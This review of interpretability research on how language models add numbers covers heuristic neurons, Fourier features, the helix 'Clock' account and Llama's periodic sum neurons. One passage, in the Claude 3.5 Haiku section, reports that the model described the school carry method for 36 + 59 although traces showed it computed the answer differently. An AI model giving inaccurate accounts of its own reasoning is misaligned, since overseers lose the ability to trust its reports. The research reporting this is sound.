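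The team itself says the model may still have memorized the rules. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* tested models including GPT-J and, according to *Pythia* (2023), found that they were more accurate on numbers that are more common in the training text. In the Pythia models, the gap in multiplication accuracy between the most and least frequent operands widened during training. Stored answers would produce such a gap, but so would rules that the model had learned better for common numbers.

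Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed components of OLMo 2 7B's MLP weights that matter little for text in general but are especially active when the model recites passages from its training data. Recitation fell sharply, and arithmetic and factual recall also got worse, while logical reasoning held up. They conclude that arithmetic depends on specialized, narrowly used parts of the weights, whether or not the model has memorized the individual sums. This would be consistent with a large collection of special-purpose rules.

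The evidence against an algorithm is weaker. The removal experiments show that the neurons matter for the prompts their labels describe, but a model that computed the last digit and approximate size of a sum in a fixed sequence of steps would contain similar neurons and fail in similar ways when they were removed. The account already includes some order, since indirect heuristics are supposed to feed later layers. Showing that the rules work independently would require testing whether removing two of them does as much damage as their separate effects predict.

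The results do count against a robust algorithm, one that works equally well for any operands. Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications, even with operands no larger than 300 and answers that fit in a single token. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* also finds shortcuts rather than a general procedure in multi-digit multiplication. Models quickly learn the first and last digits of the product but struggle with the middle ones. This pattern matches how well each digit can be predicted from only a few input digits.

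*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* studies four models that can all read a multi-digit number as one token, and it warns that models that split every number into single digits may work differently. Even for these four models, a list of rules doesn't explain how a neuron detects that the answer to 226 − 68 ends in 8. Other researchers explain this by periodic features in the model's representations of numbers.

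## Do models add numbers with periodic features?

A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is active for 8, 18, 28 and every tenth number after that. Researchers have found the same kind of repetition in the vectors that models use to represent numbers. Some propose that models use this repetition to add. In their account, the model works out the remainders the answer would leave when divided by a few numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, and combines them with an estimate of the answer's size.

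### Numbers as angles

A dial can show a number's last digit if it has ten marks, 0 to 9, spaced 36 degrees apart, and a hand that turns 36 degrees for every unit. For 15, the hand goes round one and a half times and stops at 180 degrees, on the 5. For 93, it stops at 108 degrees, on the 3.

A model can store the hand's position as two coordinates:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

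Here $n$ is the number and $T$ is the period, the amount we must add to $n$ before the hand returns to the same place. On this dial, $T$ is 10. Such a pair of coordinates is a Fourier feature. A shorter period means a higher frequency.

To add two numbers on a dial, we add their angles. With period 10, 15 + 93 gives 180 + 108 = 288 degrees, which is the mark for 8. Dials with other periods give other facts about the answer:

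| Period | Angle of 15 | Angle of 93 | Sum of the angles | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | it is even |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | it leaves 3 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° | it ends in 8 |
| 100 | 54° | 334.8° | 388.8°, or 28.8° | it ends in 08 |

The dials with shorter periods are useful because neighbouring numbers on the dial with period 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error changes the answer. On the dial with period 2, even and odd numbers are 180 degrees apart. Short periods therefore tolerate noise well but leave many possible answers. The numbers 8 and 108 have the same position on all four dials. To distinguish them, the model needs a still longer period or a linear component, a coordinate that grows steadily with the number.

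### Rough size and exact remainders in GPT-2-XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied the 48-layer model GPT-2-XL in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then solved 99.7% of the held-out test problems.

In logit lens readings between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number was seldom right but often within 10 of the right answer, so the model seems to approximate the sum first and refine it later.

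Zhou and colleagues then applied the lens separately to each layer's attention and MLP outputs. On 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and attention in layer 40 gave more weight to numbers with the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and 10. The researchers call these contributions classification. Most MLP layers also gave more weight to numbers near 108, which the researchers call approximation.

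A layer's logits for the numbers from 0 to 520 form a curve, which a Fourier transform splits into waves of different periods. Among the short waves, those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out in both attention and MLP outputs across the whole test set. (On whole numbers, a wave with period 2.5 repeats every 5, so it also carries information about the remainder after division by 5.) The MLPs also produced strong long waves, but attention did not. In the 15 + 93 example, the sum of the five largest waves in the final logits was enough to single out 108.

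To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues replaced each output with the closest vector whose logits contained no short waves, or no long ones. The cutoff was a period of 10.4, so the wave with period 10 barely counts as short. The table shows the accuracy after this filtering.

| Outputs filtered | Long waves removed (low frequency) | Short waves removed (high frequency) |
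|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the proposed roles. Without long waves in the MLP outputs, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still correct. When short waves were removed from the attention outputs, its errors were all smaller than 6, so its answers were still approximately right. In a related test, the researchers kept only one wave at a time. With the period-2 wave alone, the model got odd or even right 99.6% of the time. With the period-520 wave alone, more than 96% of its answers were wrong, but they clustered around the correct one.

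The bottom row of the table shows that the roles of attention and the MLPs overlap. Removing short waves from the MLPs alone lowered accuracy by less than two points, but when they had already been removed from attention, removing them from the MLPs too lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 27.1%. The MLPs must therefore have been supplying some information about remainders. By the same reasoning, attention contributes something to the estimate of size.

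Zhou and colleagues also gave four solved examples to two models that had not been fine-tuned on addition, GPT-J and Phi-2 (which has 2.7 billion parameters). Waves with the same periods stood out in both models' last 15 layers. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of GPT-J's errors and all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations the researchers could not examine. Error patterns are weaker evidence than the filters, because a model that added column by column and got the tens digit wrong would make the same mistakes.

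### How pre-training supplies the features

The periodic features are already present in the embedding table, before the first layer. Zhou and colleagues found periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL's number embeddings and similar patterns in other pre-trained models.

GPT-2-XL trained on the same sums from random weights, without pre-training, reached 94.4% accuracy and showed none of these waves. Its wrong answers were never off by more than 2, as we would expect if it only approximated the sums. GPT-2 small reached just 54.0% from random weights. But with frozen pre-trained embeddings and the other layers trained from random weights, it reached 100% in all five runs.

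Pre-trained embeddings clearly help, but they also order numbers by size, so this experiment does not show that the periodic part makes the difference.

A peak in the Fourier spectrum also doesn't prove that a model can use the feature. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers and Mikhail Belkin, reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined and in word embeddings that predate transformers. The same peaks appear even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, and such a count can't do arithmetic. If multiples of 10 are more common than other numbers, the count has a period of 10, but it may still give 3 and 7 the same value.

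Fu and colleagues proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to read a number's remainder from its embedding. They also trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text. A classifier could read the last digit from the transformer's embeddings with a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It did no better than chance on the embeddings of an LSTM, an older recurrent design, although the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10.

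Pre-trained transformers pass this stricter test. In models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, classifiers could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. The features depend on the contexts in which numbers appear. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, while keeping each number as common as before, the peaks remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

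The follow-up also helps explain why GPT-2-XL did not develop the waves from sums alone. When every number is one token, the task does not force a model to represent remainders, and what Fu and colleagues' models learned varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights. When operands have up to nine digits, each answer token covers three digits and is a remainder after division by 1,000. Models trained on those sums learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

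### A helix for each number

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the dials and the linear component into one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models solved with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. They propose that the vector for a number $a$ at its own position is approximately

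$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{T}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

The raised $T$ in the first line only turns the row into a column. The matrix $C$ places these coordinates in the residual stream, and the researchers fit it separately for each layer. With one period, the numbers lie on an ordinary helix, going round a circle while moving steadily along a line. The generalized helix uses nine coordinates, two for each of four circles (with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100) and one for the line they share. The researchers chose 100 partly because of a peak in the spectrum and partly because we write numbers in base 10.

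Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching in GPT-J to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone does not show this. They ran the model on a problem with a different first operand and replaced the vector at that operand with the point on the fitted helix for the original operand. They measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer, and compared the rise with that from patching in the original operand's actual vector. They also tried patching in only the part of that vector that lies along the nine directions in which the number vectors vary most, found with principal component analysis. The table gives the largest rise at any layer for addition and five other tasks.

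| Task | Actual vector | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| x, given x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual vector and outperformed the same number of principal components. Removing the helix's linear part lowered the effect only from 7.21 to 6.83, so most of the effect comes from the circles. A polynomial with a similar number of terms had an effect of 3.09.

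Several controls support the result. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the rest, while one fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

On the last three tasks, the helix did worse than the principal components. On the final task, where the answer is simply $a$, the helix had only 68% of the actual vector's effect, so copying a number seems to use information that the helix leaves out.

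Since the vectors contain a line, a model could in principle add numbers by adding their positions on it. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's number vectors. The line fit almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.997), but adding positions on it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Small deviations from the line are enough to shift a sum to a neighbouring number, and the circles with short periods can correct such errors.

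### Four steps in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark call their account of addition the Clock algorithm. The name comes from research on small transformers trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. Such a network places the numbers on several circles and adds their angles on all of them at once, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. GPT-J's version has four steps:

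| Step | Components | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Represent each operand as a helix at its own position | embedding and layer 0 | 0 |
| Copy both helices to the final token | attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14 | 0.32–0.50 |
| Build the helix of a + b | MLPs 14–18, with some help from heads | 0.50–0.64 |
| Turn that helix into logits for the answer | MLPs 19–27 and a few heads | 0.68–0.96 |

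The second step agrees with the earlier patching results, in which attention peaked at layer 13. To find the heads responsible, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched all 448 of GPT-J's heads at the final token and ranked them by effect. The top 20 together had 84% of the effect of all 448. They sorted these 20 by what each head writes and how much of its effect goes directly to the output.

Eleven heads, nine of them in layers 9 to 14, carry operands. They attend to the two numbers, and later MLPs use what they write. Five heads, four in layers 24 to 26 and one in layer 19, carry the result. At the final token, they attend to that token itself, so they move nothing between positions. They pass on the sum that earlier MLPs computed. The remaining four heads, in layers 15 to 18, attend to the operands and the final token and write a mixture of operands and sum.

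To check this classification, the researchers replaced each head's output with the helix it was supposed to write and let the five result heads affect only the logits. This kept almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect. Forcing the four mixed heads into one group or the other still kept 70%, so the boundary between the groups is not sharp. Only the mixed heads could be helping to compute the sum. Zhou and colleagues instead credit attention with the exact remainders, perhaps because their filter also removes periodic information about the operands.

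Eleven of the 28 MLP layers (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) together had 95% of the effect of all 28. Three measurements suggest that their role changes at layer 19.

One measure is how well the helix of a + b fits each MLP's output. The fit improves from layer 14 to layer 18 and gets worse at layer 19. The other is the share of each MLP's effect that reaches the logits directly. This share is small up to layer 18, so later components must be using the output of those MLPs. It is larger from layer 19 on.

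The third concerns what the MLPs read. A neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum of the residual stream that goes into its nonlinear function, cannot add angles itself because it is linear. If a preactivation varies as a wave in $a+b$, an earlier component must already have put that wave into the residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effects, about 1% of the total. With all the others mean-ablated, the model still solved 80% of the prompts. They then fitted each preactivation with the formula

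$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\Big[c_t\,t+\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}c_{Tt}\cos\Big(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{Tt})\Big)\Big]$$

where the $c$ terms set the size of each component and the $d$ terms shift its waves. Up to layer 18, the neurons mostly followed waves in $a$ and $b$ separately. From layer 19 on, they mostly followed waves in $a+b$. Replacing the real preactivations with the fitted ones kept about 75% of the performance.

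The split also fits the same-result experiment of Stolfo and colleagues, where mainly the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 still responded to the operands.

### How could an MLP add two angles?

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the operand helices go in and the helix of the sum comes out, but they could not isolate the step in between. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

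Each term on the right multiplies a coordinate of one operand by a coordinate of the other, so adding the two vectors is not enough. For 15 and 93 on the dial with period 10, the vectors point to 180 and 108 degrees, and their sum points to 144 degrees, halfway between them.

The halfway angle can still be useful, because doubling it gives 288 degrees. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes both methods as proposals for how small networks do modular addition. In vector addition, known as the Pizza algorithm, if the last digits of two numbers differ by 5, as those of 15 and 90 do, their vectors on this dial point in opposite directions and cancel out. The model then has to rely on other periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention the Pizza algorithm as one reason to think that the Clock might not be the only method a language model uses.

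They had particular doubts about Llama 3.1 8B. The helix described its operands well, but the helix of a + b described the final token less well than in GPT-J and Pythia. They suggested that Llama's gated MLPs may lead to a modified algorithm. In a gated MLP, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the sum in Llama 3.1 8B to individual neurons. They first searched the residual stream at the final token for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable effects on the answer. This led them to the MLP in layer 18, at a relative depth of 0.56. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, they could swap either operand cleanly just before this MLP but not after it, and they could swap the answer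 only after it. Plain addition followed the same pattern, though the operands were harder to separate.

Within this MLP, they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that write strongly to the subspace holding the sum. On sums of numbers from 1 to 100, changing these neurons had the following effects:

| Change to the layer 18 MLP | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.6% |
| Keep only the 28 neurons | 86.4% |
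| Set the 28 neurons to zero | 24.1% |
| Reverse the sign of the 28 neurons | 3.0% |

The neurons form separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the dial with its own period, and its neurons' contributions add up to an arrow that points roughly to the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows for periods 5, 10 and 20 all point to 2, the correct remainder for 22. Reversing the signs turns every arrow around, which may be why it does more damage than removing the neurons. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

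Gated neurons are well suited to the identity above. One neuron could multiply $\cos\alpha$ by $\cos\beta$, and another could multiply $\sin\alpha$ by $\sin\beta$ and write the product with the opposite sign. Real neurons can only approximate this, because one of the two factors first goes through the nonlinear function. Still, on questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one weighted sum that depends mainly on one operand and a second that depends mainly on the other. One of these neurons multiplies two signals, one for starting hours divisible by 5 and one for offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

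The division is less neat in plain addition, because each of the 28 neurons reads both operands through both sums. Feucht and colleagues therefore show which neurons produce the periodic features of the sum and what each contributes, but do not derive the exact formula these neurons apply. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix lacks periods 20 and 50, which may partly explain why it fitted Llama less well.

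Questions about months also test whether these features belong to a general method of adding. To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 with the same base-10 features and later converts 14 into February, although a model could instead use features that repeat every 12. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the relevant subspace from a question about months to an addition prompt, the model answered with the sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never with a month. For month questions that Llama got wrong, the transfer still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases, so many of these errors arise in the conversion, not the addition.

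The researchers could also change the answers to all these questions by altering only the periodic features, using directions found on plain addition. But they had to make the new features ten times as strong as the original ones, and steering failed on some prompts. Later layers seem to use other information too. The set of 28 neurons is probably also incomplete, because with only these neurons active, most of the additional errors occurred when both operands were large.

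### Why a sum can be off by ten

If GPT-J adds angles, its errors should reflect that. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which counts against a missed carry, the explanation Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected.

They found a more likely cause in the final logits, where the strongest wave usually had a period of 10. For 15 + 93, this wave raises the logits for 98 and 118 as much as the logit for 108, so the model depends on its weaker signal for size to choose between them. The logits also tend to decline as numbers get larger, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common. GPT-2-XL made the same kind of error when Zhou and colleagues removed the long-period waves from its MLPs.

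Carries matter again when the numbers are longer. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three 10-digit numbers and examined its last layer as it wrote each digit. The vectors in that layer reflected the sum of the current column and a continuous estimate of the carry from the columns to its right. If that estimate should be 0.97 but noise raises it to 1.02, the model carries 1 instead of 0, and the digit is off by one.

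## Are the simple rules and the periodic features rival explanations?

A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 and a feature with period 10 can carry the same information about a sum. For addition, we can translate the rule-based and periodic accounts into each other exactly. However, we cannot determine from this translation whether the model's parts work independently or follow one procedure.

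### Writing a rule as waves

The rule "the result ends in 8" equals 1 for 8, 18, 28 and so on, and 0 for every other number. We can write it as a sum of cosines:

$$\mathbb{1}[n\text{ ends in }8]=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n-8)}{10}$$

If $n$ ends in 8, all ten cosines equal 1 and the total is 1. For any other last digit, the cosines cancel and the total is 0. The term for $k=0$ is constant, and the terms for $k$ and $10-k$ are identical on whole numbers, so the sum contains five different waves, with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2.

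Zhou and colleagues found four of these periods in GPT-2-XL's outputs on addition. The fifth, about 3.3, also stood out when they fine-tuned the model on multiplication instead. The table shows that the rule still holds without the fifth period. Distances between last digits are measured around a circle, with 0 following 9, so 8 and 3 are five apart.

| Waves in the sum, besides the constant | Ends in 8 | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away | 4 away | 5 away |
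|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| 2, 5 and 10 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0 |

Numbers ending in 8 still score highest with only three waves, though by a smaller margin. Conversely, a wave with period 10 has one value for each last digit, so it is a weighted sum of ten last-digit rules.

A rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" consists mostly of long waves. The rule covers 31 consecutive numbers. The first 30 include each last digit three times, so their contributions to a wave with period 10 cancel, and only the last number contributes. The wave with period 100 is about 26 times as strong as the wave with period 10. Range rules therefore correspond to what Zhou and colleagues call approximation, and last-digit rules to what they call classification.

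Some rules need waves that nobody has reported for addition. A neuron for multiples of 13, like the one found in Llama 3 8B for multiplication, requires periods of 13, 6.5, 4.33 and so on. Feucht and colleagues tried every whole-number period from 1 to 150 on sums in Llama 3.1 8B and could reliably recover only 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

A wave and a rule can also be two stages of the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's preactivation for a sum $s$ is

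$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-8)}{10}-0.85$$

and its nonlinear function turns negative values into zero. The preactivation is 0.15 when the sum ends in 8, about −0.04 when it ends in 7 or 9, and lower for all other digits. The input is a smooth wave, but the neuron is active only for sums ending in 8. The two research teams looked at different sides of this step. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to preactivations, while Nikankin and colleagues compared rules with the activations that come out of the nonlinear function. Both teams studied GPT-J, so they may have described some of the same neurons differently.

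None of this shows how a neuron comes to respond to sums ending in 8. It might compute its response from the operands, independently of all other neurons, or earlier layers might build one representation of the sum that many later neurons use. A plot of the neuron's activity against the sum could look the same in both cases.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the connections between such rules in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, made of features that are mostly inactive at any one time. It resembles the transcoder used on GPT-2 small, except that each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer on a given prompt. They labelled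 the addition features by plotting their activity at the "=" for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

On "36 + 59", information follows two main paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that finds its last digit. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates another for sums near 92. In the second, features for operands ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together the paths identify 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

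The researchers call features like "6 + 9" lookup-table features, because they link a combination of inputs to a property of the sum. They also explain why a model needs such a step. A plain neuron's preactivation adds up what it reads about each operand, so we can write it as $p(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)$. It follows that

$$p(1,4)+p(2,3)=p(1,3)+p(2,4)$$

A plain neuron that reads the operands separately adds one contribution from each, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the neuron is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so the neuron must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. It therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and neither can the replacement's features. Result rules need an earlier layer to combine the operands, so the collection of rules already has some order. Gated neurons, like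 those in Llama, multiply two such combinations of the operands and can avoid this constraint.

To test the paths, the researchers reversed the sign of chosen groups of features in the real model. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" should likewise have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Reversing the features for approximate size weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. These results support the separation of the paths better than they support any exact prediction of the altered answer.

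A replacement test came closer to an exact prediction. The "6 + 9" feature is also active in some academic citations, where the model predicts the year a journal published a volume. In one citation, replacing this feature with the one for "9 + 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the procedure taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers traced how the model computed the answer in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of that procedure.

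### What the replacement model leaves out

The replacement covers only the MLP layers. The researchers held the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, so their graphs cannot show why a head attends to 36 or 59, or how a change in the features would change where it attends. This may matter less for addition than for other tasks, because the heads mainly have to fetch the same few tokens each time.

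The replacement is also inexact. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, so the graph is missing part of what the MLP layers write. Even a replacement that reproduced the outputs exactly could compute them differently. Since one feature can represent computation spread over several layers, the graph shows only roughly at what depth Claude computes the sum.

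Another limitation is that the training rewards a replacement in which few features are active at a time. A last-digit rule is active for a tenth of all sums, while a smooth wave is nonzero for nearly all of them, so this method will tend to find rules even if the model uses waves. The researchers themselves suspect that some of the less important, roughly periodic features are by-products of a periodic representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's method favors waves, because they chose a formula made of waves before fitting it.

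The Anthropic researchers also found important features for sums that start with certain digits. A combination of a few waves does not describe these features well, which suggests that the helix omits something, though its fit was never perfect.

### Does one procedure coordinate the parts?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as an unordered combination of rules and call Fourier features "only a partial view". They object that Zhou and colleagues mainly studied a model fine-tuned on addition, and that many other kinds of features contribute across the four operations. The first objection is weaker now that Kantamneni and Tegmark have found the helix in three models without fine-tuning. The second is still reasonable, because the helix did worse than principal components on division and on multiplication by 1.5, and the neuron for multiples of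 13 does not fit the known periods.

Kantamneni and Tegmark see the Clock as evidence that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms. They compare its circles to decimal digits, which repeat with periods of 10, 100 and so on. But they acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model combines. Models of other sizes may have learned different algorithms, and models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma 2 9B, need further steps to combine the digits.

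Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues contrast their rules with a robust algorithm, which would work for any operands. The Clock is an algorithm in the weaker sense of a fixed series of steps. GPT-J can carry out those steps and still get a fifth of its sums wrong.

Feucht and colleagues provide the best evidence that the rules share an intermediate result, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. They transferred sums from month questions to addition prompts, and also in the reverse direction. For example, they transferred the sum from "6 + 8 =" to a question about months, where the expected answer was February. Transfers from addition prompts gave the expected answer in at least 40% of cases for each of months, weekdays and hours. Rules that only raised the logits of number tokens could not explain this, since "February" is not a number. The model seems to have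 a sum that later layers can convert into different kinds of answer.

The same neurons also serve several tasks. Feucht and colleagues used the same threshold that selected the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 and found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the hour neurons were among the 28.

Some of these neurons individually look like simple rules. One of the two period-2 neurons responds to an even and an odd number, whose sum is odd, and the other responds to two even numbers, whose sum is even. They write in opposite directions, so together they produce the period-2 feature. The groups for different periods write at right angles to one another, so the model can add their contributions without interference.

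For addition, the evidence therefore favours a mixture of the two accounts. Groups of rule-like neurons work in parallel on size and remainders, as in a bag of heuristics, but they build a shared sum that later layers use, as in the Clock. This fits Baeumel and colleagues' suggestion that heuristic neurons are parts of larger digit circuits. It is less clear whether the mixture extends to multiplication and division, where there is much less evidence for a shared periodic result.

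### Does attention compute the remainders?

Zhou and colleagues say that attention computes the exact remainders in GPT-2-XL, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that MLPs do nearly all the computation in GPT-J. Two properties of the GPT-2-XL evidence may explain the conflict.

First, the filter removed short waves from every attention output, whether they encoded operands or results. A head that brings 93 to the final token may write a wave that favours numbers ending in 3, and the filter would remove that wave too. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that GPT-2-XL needs periodic information from attention, but it doesn't show that attention computed that information.

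Second, a late attention head can write out a sum that has already been computed. The five result heads that Kantamneni and Tegmark identified in GPT-J do this. A head that reads only its own position acts linearly on the vector there, apart from normalization, so it cannot add the angles itself. The logit lens, however, would make it look as if the head were computing the remainder.

GPT-J's result heads probably account for some of the periodic attention outputs that Zhou and colleagues also saw in its last 15 layers. Similar heads could explain the periodic outputs in GPT-2-XL, where the clearest example is attention in layer 40 of 48. That layer's relative depth is 0.83, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for GPT-J's four result heads, which are in layers 24 to 26. This is an inference from one model to another, and GPT-2-XL, unlike GPT-J, had been fine-tuned on addition.

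Another arithmetic circuit shows that the lens can mislead. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines late heads whose outputs point to the answer. In the output of the strongest, head 28.18, the answer ranked first in 22% of cases and in the top three in 46%. But the head attended more than four times as much to the start-of-text marker as to the operands, and removing the head left the circuit's accuracy at 100%. Other heads may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that late attention as a whole is dispensable.

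The same-result swap that separated operands from results in GPT-J would directly test whether late attention in GPT-2-XL still carries operands. For example, 15 + 93 and 17 + 91 both equal 108, so exchanging their late attention outputs should disrupt the answer only if those outputs still carry operands. The answer would also stay intact if a head calculated the remainder itself, so the experimenters would have to check whether the head's output changes when they alter the sum in the MLP layers before it.

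### An experiment that could separate the accounts

In small networks, researchers can compare neurons with a formula worked out in advance. *Assign and Add* (2026) does this for a transformer whose second MLP layer performs modular addition. One neuron's preactivations across all operand pairs match the predicted wave almost perfectly. No such complete formula exists for a large language model, so an experiment has to compare what the two accounts predict after an intervention.

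An experimenter could change the shared sum and watch the heuristic neurons in later layers. On "36 + 59 =", this would mean rotating Llama's periodic features for the sum forward by one unit after layer 18, while leaving the operands unchanged. The rotation would be 180 degrees for period 2, 72 for period 5, 36 for period 10 and correspondingly less for longer periods. If later neurons use the shared sum, those for results ending in 5 should switch off, those for results ending in 6 should switch on, and the answer should become 96. If each neuron instead works from the operands, most should continue to favour 95. Holding the later neurons at their original values in a second run would show whether the answer changes through them or by another route.

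The steering experiments by Feucht and colleagues come closest to this, and their success favours a shared sum. But the steering worked only with greatly strengthened features, so later layers may also draw on the operands or on other information about the result. Feucht and colleagues also measured how the model's answers changed, not how individual heuristic neurons responded.

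## Do the locations hold for other wordings, longer numbers and other architectures?

Transformers appear to move operands near the middle of the model and compute the result after that, but most of the evidence comes from short sums written in symbols, with operands and answers that each fit into one token. Word problems, number words and longer numbers change what a model has to do before it can add. Many newer models also organize their attention differently from GPT-J.

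### The same calculation in symbols, code and word problems

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The models' tokenizers keep every integer from 0 to 999 whole, so every answer was a single token. The researchers kept only problems that the model solved. For each operation and format, they used 100 prompts to find the important neurons and another 100 to test them.

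They first trained linear probes to read the answer at the final token. The table gives the first layer where a probe was right more than half the time and the best accuracy at any layer.

| Model | Layers | First readable | Relative depth | Best, symbols | Best, code | Best, word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 19 | 0.59 | 92.4% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 89.1% | 96.4% | 90.0% |
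| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 14 | 0.88 | 73.3% | 78.4% | 69.5% |

Within each model, the answer becomes readable at the same layer in all three formats. In Llama 3 8B this is layer 19, later than the layer 16 that Nikankin and colleagues reported. The delay may be because the probes were trained to distinguish about 990 answers with fewer than ten prompts for each. The smallest model reaches the threshold much later in relative depth, perhaps because addition takes a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share of them.

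The researchers then ranked the MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B from layer 16 on, separately for each format, by how much patching them changed the answer. The three rankings agreed most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Depending on the operation, all three formats shared 733 to 803 neurons, or about 50 per layer, which is a third of one percent of each layer's neurons.

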